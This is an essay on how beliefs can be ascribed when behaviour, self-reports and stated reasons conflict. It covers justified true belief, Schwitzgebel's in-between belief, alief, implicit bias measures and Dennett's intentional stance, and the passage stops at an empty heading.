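# How to ascribe beliefs to an agent whose behaviour, self-reports and stated reasons may mislead

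## Why can justified true belief not simply be checked?

To ascribe a belief to someone is to claim that they believe a particular proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it covers the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, so most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk.

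People constantly ascribe beliefs, mostly to explain and predict one another's behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows this can guess that he will stay away.

The evidence for what a person believes comes from what they do, what they say they believe and the reasons they give, and all of it can mislead. The same difficulty arises with AI language models, which answer questions and explain their answers in fluent prose. It also extends to knowledge, because the best-known definition of knowledge is justified true belief. On that definition, establishing that a person knows something requires establishing what they believe and why.

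### The three conditions

Philosophers abbreviate the classical definition as JTB, for "justified true belief". A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P; and
3. S is justified in believing P.

*Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) recounts how the philosopher Norman Malcolm tried out conditions of this kind on an everyday example in 1952. A group plans a walk in a gorge, and one member protests that it is probably dry at this season. A friend disagrees. If she has no particular reason and the group finds a stream, Malcolm would say that she was right but did not know. If she points out that it rained three days ago and that water usually flows for at least that long after rain, he is inclined to say that she knew. If she saw plenty of water there that morning, he has no hesitation in saying so. But if she saw the water that morning and the group finds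 the gorge dry, she only believed that there would be water, even though her evidence is exactly as good as in the previous case.

Malcolm also considered a version in which the friend cites the rain but adds that she does not feel absolutely sure. He denied that she knows, and concluded that knowing requires confidence. This is close to how philosophers now read the belief condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the condition requires outright belief, which is something like having settled the question, and thinking that something is probably true is not enough.

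Textbooks commonly trace the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Plato. Rebus Community's *the analysis of knowledge*, for instance, finds it in a passage of the *Meno* on the difference between knowledge and correct opinion. Recent historical work disputes this origin. In *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (2015), Dutant says that people who call the definition traditional usually cite Plato, Kant and Russell, and that he knows of no other candidates in the Western tradition before the mid-twentieth century. Verhaegh examined nine English-language textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the time held that someone who knows something does not *believe* it. Verhaegh traces the definition to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Pierre Le Morvan, in *More on knowledge before Gettier*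 (2024), also rejects the traditional story and asks when it first appeared in print.

Much of the definition's fame comes from a 1963 paper in which Edmund Gettier challenged it with cases of justified true belief that are not knowledge. Nearly all epistemologists accept that such cases exist, but most still regard each of the three conditions as necessary, so the question of how to check them remains.

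### What an observer has to establish

The observer can check the first condition by walking to the gorge and looking. Some truths are hard or even impossible to establish. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever checks it, it may have landed heads although no one can tell. Even so, the observer only has to investigate the water or the coin, and need not find out anything about the person whose knowledge is in question.

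The same trip to the gorge does not show who believes what. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm illustrates this in *Perceiving* (1957) with the sentence "James believes there are tigers in India", which implies neither that there are tigers in India nor that there are none. The same is true of the sentence's denial. Chisholm treated this independence as a mark of sentences about mental attitudes. An observer therefore needs evidence about James to settle what he believes, because even a complete survey of Indian wildlife would not settle it.

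An observer cannot tell whether someone's belief is justified just by checking whether good evidence for it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores a great deal of excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then superstitiously concludes that it is dangerous when she sees a black cat cross the street. She has good reason to believe the proposition, which philosophers call propositional justification. But because she believes it on account of the cat, her belief lacks doxastic justification, the kind that the definition of knowledge usually involves. The observer therefore has to find the *basis* of the belief, the grounds on which the person actually holds it. Even an observer with all the crime figures could not use them to distinguish Ingrid from a neighbour who had read them and drawn the obvious conclusion.

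Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, but the observer's task is much the same whoever is right. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified if it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, and that what evidence a person has depends only on their mental states. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. An observer could measure the track record of reading crime figures, or of watching cats, without examining anyone's mind, but would still have to find out which of the two produced Ingrid's belief.

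An agent may be justified in holding a belief even if it cannot explain why. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, but they have never tried to justify it and would not know how to if asked.

All this is easy to overlook in Malcolm's scene. The friend says that it rained three days ago, and the reader assumes that this is why she expects water. Whoever invents a thought experiment can stipulate what a character believes and on what basis, but someone standing next to the friend at the gorge would only have heard what she said.

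### How each kind of evidence misleads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but wants to keep this opinion private. He may well applaud at the right moments and praise the trials when a colleague asks about them. His behaviour and his self-report would then both suggest a belief he does not hold.

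A self-report can mislead even when the speaker is honest. A father might tell his friends, and himself, that his son has stopped drinking, and mean it, yet mark the level on the whisky bottle every evening and refuse to lend his son the car. A credible promise of anonymity might well lead the Muscovite to tell the truth, but the father would only repeat what he already says, because he isn't knowingly hiding anything.

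With stated reasons there is a further risk, because a person can be right about what she believes and wrong about why. Suppose that a neighbour asks Ingrid, a week after the cat, why she thinks the area dangerous. She remembers the burglary figures that she had ignored and cites them, perhaps in complete sincerity. It is a good explanation, and she has made it up after the fact. An observer who accepted it would credit her with knowledge that she lacks. (The figures may by now have become her actual grounds, in which case the observer would be right. Her answer sounds the same either way.)

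### Chisholm's objection

One natural remedy is to trust what people do over what they say. Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers went further and tried to explain belief itself in terms of behaviour. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle treated believing as a tendency to do many different kinds of things. In his example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can alone, keeps a coat within reach and plants out extra seedlings.

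The standard objection goes back at least to Chisholm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an umbrella. A person who believes that it will rain will tend to take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. If her other beliefs or desires were different, the same belief could lead to different conduct. Behaviour is therefore evidence of a particular belief only given some assumption about what else the person believes and wants. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or may expect rain and enjoy it, and someone who takes it may be returning it to its owner.

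Chisholm's own argument is more thorough, because he tries to repair the behavioural definition and works out what follows from each repair. He starts with expectation, which he considers one of the simplest mental attitudes and his opponents' best hope. On the definition he tests, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt, where "disrupt" might mean something like surprise or shock. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes.

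Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, in which case the fulfilment does not occur. The definition then needs a clause about whom he takes her to be. He might meet her at the railway station while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so the definition needs another clause about where he believes he is. If he is not much concerned about her and his visit is short, he may feel nothing either way. Adding "provided he looks for her" is not enough, because a man who is looking may have more pressing desires. Each of these clauses contains a word like "believes", "looks for" or "desires", which the definition was meant to do without.

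Peter Geach raised much the same objection against Ryle in 1957. Readers recognise the gardener's conduct as expecting rain only because they assume he wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who expected rain but wanted the garden ruined would act differently. Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market place at Uttoxeter. If Johnson stood there bareheaded waiting for a shower, nobody could have told that he expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

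In a 1999 chapter on Ryle, U. T. Place quotes Geach's argument but denies that it is fatal. By Ohm's law, the current through a conductor depends on both voltage and resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict it. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that determine behaviour only in combination. This seems a fair defence of Ryle's account of what belief is, but it does little to help an observer work out what someone believes. A current of two amperes could come from ten volts across five ohms or twenty volts across ten ohms. An electrician can tell which by measuring the voltage separately. There is no comparable meter for desires, which the observer usually has to infer from the same behaviour, though formal methods exist for inferring beliefs and desires together from a person's choices.

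### What belief is, and how to tell

Ryle's account and Chisholm's objection concern what belief *is*. How anyone can tell what a person believes is a separate question, though philosophers have sometimes deliberately merged the two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism, Carl Hempel once held that a statement about temperature means no more than the facts people use to test it, such as the level of the mercury in a thermometer. He likewise treated "Paul has a toothache" as an abbreviation for Paul's weeping, his gestures and his answers when asked what is wrong. Hempel later gave this view up. The dispute about belief is narrower. Most sides agree that acting as though P were true is good evidence of believing P, but they disagree about whether the tendency to act that way is the belief itself or only an outward sign of it.

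Such a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances is called a disposition. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry. In an example from the Stanford entry on belief, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous even when he isn't thinking about them. A judgement is the conscious act of affirming a proposition at a particular moment. Harry makes one when he thinks about plaid ties and affirms that they are hideous, and his disposition remains after that act is over.

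Belief also seems to come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. But a person can have a higher credence in something she does not believe outright than in something she does. The holder of a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as unsettled, yet believe outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. So measuring a person's confidence in a claim is not enough to show that she believes it.

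There are three main accounts of what belief is. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role in thought and action. Dispositionalists hold that it is to have the dispositions typical of those who believe it. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour.

Belief is hard to check on any of these accounts. A representationalist who found the right representation in someone's head would still have to show that the person uses it in reasoning and planning. A dispositionalist needs facts about what a person would do, feel and silently think in circumstances that may never arise. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), notes that the list of dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge can be continued indefinitely.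 On Schwitzgebel's account, the Muscovite's belief consists partly in the disapproval he feels in private, which others cannot observe. Interpretationists tie belief most closely to visible behaviour, but the two best known, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a person equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. The father with the whisky bottle might be such a case, because his judgements fit one belief and much of what he does fits the opposite one.

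## What do people believe when their words and conduct conflict?

The father with the whisky bottle may be hiding something from himself, but for some people even an honest look inward would not settle what they believe. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes three such people.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case that the races are equally intelligent compelling, and defends it sincerely and often. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes a good comment, she is more surprised than she would be by the same comment from a white or Asian student, and the bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to think a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying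 to change.

Kaipeng has read the Stoics and agrees with them that death is not bad. He reaffirms this whenever he thinks about it. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also tries to put off his death in ways that a sense of duty does not fully explain.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be shut for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, yet he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning although his new route passes the cleaner's.

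Philosophers' accounts of similar cases suggest four answers to whether Juliet believes that all races are equally intelligent: she does, she believes the opposite, she switches between the two, or she believes both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all four and holds that she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. He acknowledges that these philosophers did not discuss his exact cases, so he is extending their accounts.

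### Siding with what people say

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes in equality. Zimmerman's argument starts from how we treat people who hold false beliefs. In his example, someone absent-mindedly carries the rubbish to where the bin used to stand. It would be odd to say he doesn't know where the bin is, or to try to argue him out of a mistake. The same goes for Ben, who has read the email and accepts what it says.

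Schwitzgebel replies that we sometimes react as if people believe what they say, and sometimes as if they believe what their conduct suggests. Ben can call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open. People can praise Juliet for assessing the research well and still blame her for what she assumes about her students.

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, attributes the contrary behaviour to a state she calls *alief*, a cluster of linked associations that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. Either the surroundings or a thought can trigger it. Her opening case is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, or they would stay off, yet some cling to the side. Their alief combines the look of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to retreat.

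Another of her cases comes from her own life. She had flown to Baltimore without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him that she needed it because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She can hardly have forgotten a fact she was stating, and she was not checking in case the wallet was there after all.

Gendler denies that aliefs are beliefs for two main reasons. Unlike aliefs, beliefs change in response to evidence, and believing something involves accepting it as true, which an alief does not require. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues in which participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles and then labelled the bottles, one of them "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The participants were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with sugar from that bottle.

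The claim about evidence is the most vulnerable part of this. Schwitzgebel points out that habits often respond to evidence quickly. Someone who starts parking in a new place may turn the right way out of the office that same evening without thinking about it. Considered judgements, by contrast, can resist evidence. He suspects many liberals would be very slow to change their minds about race and intelligence if good evidence against their view emerged.

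Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, adds the example of a baseball fielder who runs to where the ball will land but cannot say where that is. What he sees guides his running but not what he can say. Marley-Payne also imagines a teenager who would revise his opinion of the job market if his friends corrected him, but not if his family told him the same thing. If beliefs must be sensitive to evidence, Juliet's words and her actions both seem to meet this requirement imperfectly.

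Others doubt that the new category is needed. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, objects to Zimmerman's related proposal that the more automatic an action is, the smaller the part belief plays in it. Mandelbaum argues that the same states cause both automatic and carefully controlled actions. For example, someone who reaches for a light switch without thinking presumably uses the same information about its location as someone who gropes for it deliberately.

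Alief seems to fit the Skywalk better than it fits Juliet. Schwitzgebel himself agrees that someone trembling on a glass floor believes the floor is solid, because the trembling is a narrow and arguably excusable departure from how a believer would act. Juliet's departures are much broader and include conscious judgements, such as judging one applicant less able than another, which are hard to see as mere association.

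### Siding with what people do

David Hunter would say that Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. He thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would further one's plans if it were true. He allows that a person can judge one of her own beliefs to be false. She is then alienated from it, much as a smoker can disown a craving for a cigarette.

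Schwitzgebel has some sympathy for this view. If he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would ascribe the racist one, because it captures what matters to Juliet's students and colleagues. But nobody says "I believe that black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false". The verdict also leaves out which side Juliet takes in an argument, how she reasons when she reflects, and what she thinks of the research. Hunter's own definition creates a further problem. Rejecting a proposition as false is already one way of not treating it as true, so someone alienated from a belief can only partly meet his condition for having it.

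### Switching sides, or taking both

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases a person's degree of belief is highly sensitive to context. Ben's credence that the bridge is shut would be high when he reads the email and low when he is driving. This is quite plausible for Ben, as Schwitzgebel admits, but less so for Juliet. While she mows the lawn and thinks about nothing in particular, neither context applies, yet people do not stop having beliefs when their minds are elsewhere. Both contexts can also apply at once. She might agree with every conclusion in a black student's essay defending racial equality and still give it too low a mark.

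Brie Gertler appears to hold that someone like Juliet has both beliefs, though Schwitzgebel is not certain that this is her view. Her reason may be that sincere avowal and a general pattern of spontaneous reactions are each enough for belief. Schwitzgebel objects that "she believes it and she believes the opposite" leaves a listener with no idea what to expect. The speaker has to add that Juliet argues like an egalitarian and grades like someone who is not, and once this is clear, he thinks, the claim about two beliefs adds nothing. The objection is strong if ascribing a belief only describes how someone tends to act, think and feel, but weaker if beliefs are items stored in the head, because a person could store two that conflict.

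### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that Juliet believes in racial equality or to deny it. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Someone who only wants a child to play games on it could get a simple answer about whether it is stable, but a careful answer would say when it crashes.

In-between belief is different from a middling credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in racial equality would hesitate when asked about it, and Juliet does not. It also doesn't depend on missing information. Schwitzgebel argues that even someone who knew all about how Juliet argues, grades and feels should not give an unqualified yes or no when asked whether she believes in racial equality.

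Tumulty (2014) defends this verdict in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*. She argues that its opponents assume that a person who fails at one cognitive activity must be succeeding at another. If Juliet does not fully have the egalitarian belief, they look for some other state that she is fully in, such as a racist belief or an alief. Tumulty thinks it can be enough to say that Juliet aspires to an egalitarian attitude and falls short.

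Tumulty reserves this treatment for conflicts that remain after ordinary investigation. Her example is Colin, who is enthusiastic about sharing the housework equally but avoids the laundry. If cleaning products give him asthma, his avoidance is not puzzling. But if he happily washes the car with a strong detergent, the asthma explains little, and it is again unclear what he believes. Anyone inclined to call a belief in-between should check for such explanations first, because many apparent conflicts disappear once the person's other beliefs and desires are known.

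Schwitzgebel also has a practical argument against siding with what people say. If our beliefs are whatever we sincerely avow, then people who have the right opinions about race can congratulate themselves and examine themselves no further. He says openly that he does not think there is a factually correct metaphysics of belief, only better and worse ways of conceptualising the world, given our values and the empirical facts. Philosophers who think there is a fact about what Juliet believes, including many representationalists, have no reason to accept this argument.

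### Stereotypes and excuses

The in-between verdict follows naturally from the theory in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Its central notion is the *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a belief or a character trait. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes flaring up at small provocations and being slow to calm down. Being hot-tempered is just matching that stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is likewise just matching the stereotype for that belief.

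A belief's stereotype includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, have certain conscious experiences and draw certain conclusions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to offer one to a thirsty guest, feel surprised if they find the fridge empty, and infer that there is beer in the house. To believe something is to match that belief's stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

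Whether it is appropriate to say that someone believes something depends on why we are asking. A child revising for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she is unsure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher who wants to predict her mark on a quiz about dates could say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. For other purposes that short description would be misleading, even though her state of mind is the same.

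People often fail to do what the stereotype for a belief suggests, for reasons unrelated to the belief. Joe knows that there is beer in his fridge, but he offers his guest none because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel calls such reasons excusing conditions, and they do not count against ascribing the belief. A sincere denial that he has any beer would count against it, provided Joe understood the question. The difference is roughly that stingy Joe will behave like any other believer once the guest leaves, whereas a sincere denial suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in other ways too.

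Schwitzgebel can accept Chisholm's objection because he is not trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. But he offers no rule for telling excuses from real departures, and he doubts that anyone will find one. An observer has to judge how widely the pattern is likely to break down and how much that matters, and two observers may judge differently. A friend of Juliet's might blame a harsh mark on tiredness where one of her students would not.

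### Beliefs as stored representations

Schwitzgebel thinks representationalism has trouble with these cases, because a mind either has a representation stored or does not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reply in *Against dispositionalism* that storage can be more complicated than this, because people keep their beliefs in separate fragments that may contradict one another. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. On this account, Juliet has stored both an egalitarian belief and a racist one. Her speech and conscious planning draw on the egalitarian belief, while her unreflective behaviour draws on the racist one. Ben has stored the news about the bridge but fails to access it on the road.

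Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think that Schwitzgebel's in-between cases are of different kinds. In their view, someone who can no longer recall an old friend's name but can pick it out of a list still has the belief about the name and is losing access to it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend the idea in debates, has conflicting beliefs.

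Moore and Botterill put Ben and Juliet in a different category, in which a conscious belief is in tension with information the person is not directly conscious of. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they cannot see an object but still walk around it. Representationalism alone does not settle what Juliet believes, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also defend it but attribute a racist belief to her, while Moore and Botterill attribute something closer to an alief.

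Defenders of the representational view say it explains behaviour better. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that, similarly, a disposition to act causes nothing without a mental event such as the activation of a representation. They cite an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The correct pile was the same, but the second group had to think about the task using negations. A dispositionalist can report that the second group was slower, but cannot explain why without talking about how people represent the task.

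Their other main evidence is research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no reason and then asked them to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those who received $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task had not been so bad.

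Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply this to Geraldine, a mother in an example of Schwitzgebel's. She suspects her son smokes marijuana, usually denies it even to herself, and deplores the parenting of a friend whose daughter uses drugs. They say dissonance theory predicts her harshness towards the friend, whereas Schwitzgebel can only list it among her dispositions.

Dissonance research is less reliable than they suggest. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported a related experiment, run in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who were told they could refuse did not change their attitudes more than students who were given no choice, although the theory predicts that they should.

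Moore and Botterill also object that most beliefs have no stereotype. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, depending on what she wants. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular connection with conduct. A dispositionalist could reply that whoever believes this will also infer that Napoleon died on an island, and will be surprised to read that he died in Paris. That seems right, but then much of the stereotype consists of inferences rather than behaviour. Moore and Botterill would say that the belief causes these inferences and does not consist of them.

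Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, replies that something in the brain certainly explains Juliet's pattern, but that it need not be a stored sentence. He compares insisting on one to insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E". He also points out that the storage view has an odd consequence, since Mandelbaum holds that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper stores the claim and so believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory conflicts with everyday ascriptions of belief, but they would rather trust the science.

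The two sides are closer on Juliet than this suggests. Moore and Botterill concede that having a representation does not settle what a person *really* believes, and that the answer can be vague. The two sides still disagree about whether anything is left to find out once all Juliet's dispositions are known. Schwitzgebel says nothing is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there may be a good deal, some of it testable. For example, other things being equal, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to work out.

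### How well indirect measures predict conduct

Juliet is fictional, so her case cannot show how often real people's conduct departs from what they sincerely say. Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes without asking about them directly, most often with the Implicit Association Test. In a typical version, described in *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious*, participants quickly sort words or images on a screen to the left or the right. One side might stand for "African American" and "Good" and the other for "European American" and "Bad", with the pairings reversed in another round. If a participant is slower and makes more mistakes with one set of pairings than with the other, researchers infer that she associates those paired categories less strongly.

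In 2009, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between scores on the Implicit Association Test and people's behaviour, judgements and physiological responses. Self-reports were better predictors overall, with a correlation of 0.36, but the test better predicted behaviour between black and white people. Later reviews that focused on relations between social groups found weaker correlations. Frederick Oswald and colleagues found one of about 0.15 in 2013. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found one of about 0.1 in 2019, across 217 reports and some 36,000 participants, with large differences between studies.

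A correlation of 0.27 means that test scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in what people do, and a correlation of 0.1 means they account for about 1 per cent. Effects this small could still add up across many people and decisions, but they are of little use to an observer who wants to know how one particular professor will treat her next student.

There is also reason to doubt that what the test measures causes the conduct. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies of ways to change people's scores. Many of the methods worked, though usually only slightly, and behaviour did not change to match. Most of the studies lasted a single session, so they can't rule out slower effects.

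Jenson (2015) argues that if something is real, independent ways of measuring it should agree. What people report and what their non-verbal behaviour indicates disagree so badly that Jenson concludes there may be no such thing as belief. But a weak instrument would also produce disagreement, and the figures above suggest that the most popular instrument is weak. Those figures don't show how many people are like Juliet, whose bias appears over years of grading, hiring and conversation rather than in a short computer test.

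The figures also bear on a dispute about whether implicit biases are beliefs. According to Spaulding's *Beliefs and biases* (2021), one side says that they are too unstable and too insensitive to evidence to be beliefs, while the other says that they are stable enough, respond to some evidence and guide action, if sometimes haphazardly. Given the figures, "haphazardly" seems accurate. Some of the confusion comes from the word "implicit". Mandelbaum and Ballarini's encyclopedia entry on belief (2025) notes that in social psychology the word refers to how researchers test for an attitude, not to how the mind stores it. A biased score is therefore not in itself a sign of a hidden racist belief.

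### Two uses of belief ascription

Schwitzgebel has also suggested why people disagree about cases like Juliet's. We ascribe beliefs partly to report what someone would say, and partly to predict and explain what they will do. Usually one ascription does both. If a professor believes that her class starts at two, she will say so when asked and turn up at two.

He shows how the uses can call for different answers with the example of Ralph, a professor who argues sincerely that women are as intelligent as men. Ralph comes home full of praise for his brilliant new graduate students, all of them men. When his wife asks about two women in the seminar, he says that they don't seem quite as promising. She asks whether he really believes what he says about equality, which is a fair question. But if someone researching professors' opinions asked Ralph the same thing and he answered "sort of", he would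 wrongly suggest that he doubts the evidence.

So the best short answer seems to depend on what the listener wants to know. We can tell someone choosing speakers for a debate on race and intelligence that Juliet believes in equality. When one black student asks another whether to take Juliet's class, "no, she doesn't think we're as smart" is a fair reply. *Alief or belief?* (Albahari 2013) also proposes a contextual approach to ascribing belief, as an alternative to Gendler's.

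This does not mean that what Juliet thinks, feels and does varies with who is asking. Both short answers leave out something true about her and will mislead a listener who needs to know it. A dean deciding whether Juliet should chair the admissions committee needs to know both how she argues and how she grades. Research by questionnaire can mislead in the same way. Schwitzgebel warns that a survey asking people how much they value wealth or authority measures what they say, which may be a poor guide to how they live.

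Avowals also complicate the division because they are partly commitments. When Juliet says that she believes in equality, she gives other people grounds to hold her to it, and she may change her conduct as a result. Tumulty likewise thinks that ascribing an attitude to someone can help bring it about. A prediction based only on how Juliet has graded so far would not account for that possible change, though her past efforts to correct herself have had limited success and sometimes turned into condescension.

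## Is a belief whatever best predicts behaviour?

One reason to say what Juliet believes is to predict how she will treat her students. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) builds a theory of belief on this use. The theory takes something from each of two views that people tend to regard as the only options. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about a person's insides and outsiders can only make educated guesses about it. On the second, it is like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends on what the person judging is interested in. Dennett thinks that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that an observer can see it only by adopting a particular strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm it only by checking how well the strategy works.

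### Three ways of predicting

Dennett compares this strategy with two others. Someone who takes the *physical stance* finds out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But alarm clocks aren't designed to work when filled with liquid helium, so we would need the physical stance to predict what one would do then.

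The *intentional stance* has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to ascribe all the truths that matter to the agent and that its experience has made available. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But we would not ascribe to him a belief about the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, because he had no interest in it, even though he could easily have worked it out. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood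 because Jones told him so and he correctly believes that Jones is clever and meant no deception.

The desires are familiar ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with whatever the agent thinks will lead to these. Some desires are so specific that only speech could reveal them, such as a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. But Dennett warns that speech can also make an attitude look more exact than it was. In his joke, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. He thinks people constantly put their beliefs into words that are more precise than the beliefs themselves, and that this makes it tempting to think of beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

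The observer begins by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, meaning it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. She then relaxes this assumption as circumstances require. Her predictions will rarely be exact. For example, nobody can foresee every move of a good chess player, but perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, and the player will very probably choose one of those.

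### The Martians and the stockbroker

The intentional stance works on much more than people. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second best. This suggests that the stance might work on anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new about the lectern this way, because we already knew it would stay put and picked the beliefs and desires to match. With people, the intentional stance lets us make predictions that we could not make any other way.

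Perhaps we need to talk about beliefs only because we are not clever enough to predict behaviour in other ways. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to talk about what it believes. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who have no need to talk about our beliefs either, because they can predict every movement of every human body from physics alone. If a believer is just something whose behaviour is too hard to predict in other ways, then we are believers from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

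Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. He could have placed the order in countless other ways, or somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see what these possible events have in common have missed a pattern, like someone who has studied one spark plug in detail without realising that a different kind would work in the same socket.

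He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, hears that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that will happen on the road, including the braking that avoids a collision. The human's success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

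Dennett himself points out a flaw in this story. A Martian who competes with a human already treats the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett concludes that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with.

Dennett uses the Martian story to make a good case that the patterns are there whether or not anyone looks for them, but his conclusion goes further. He holds that to believe a proposition is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. A representationalist could accept everything Dennett says about the stockbroker and add that the pattern exists because of representations in the stockbroker's head. Dennett thinks some version of that hypothesis will probably turn out to be true, but he insists that it is a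 separate claim and that doubting it is no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

### Interpreting a stranger

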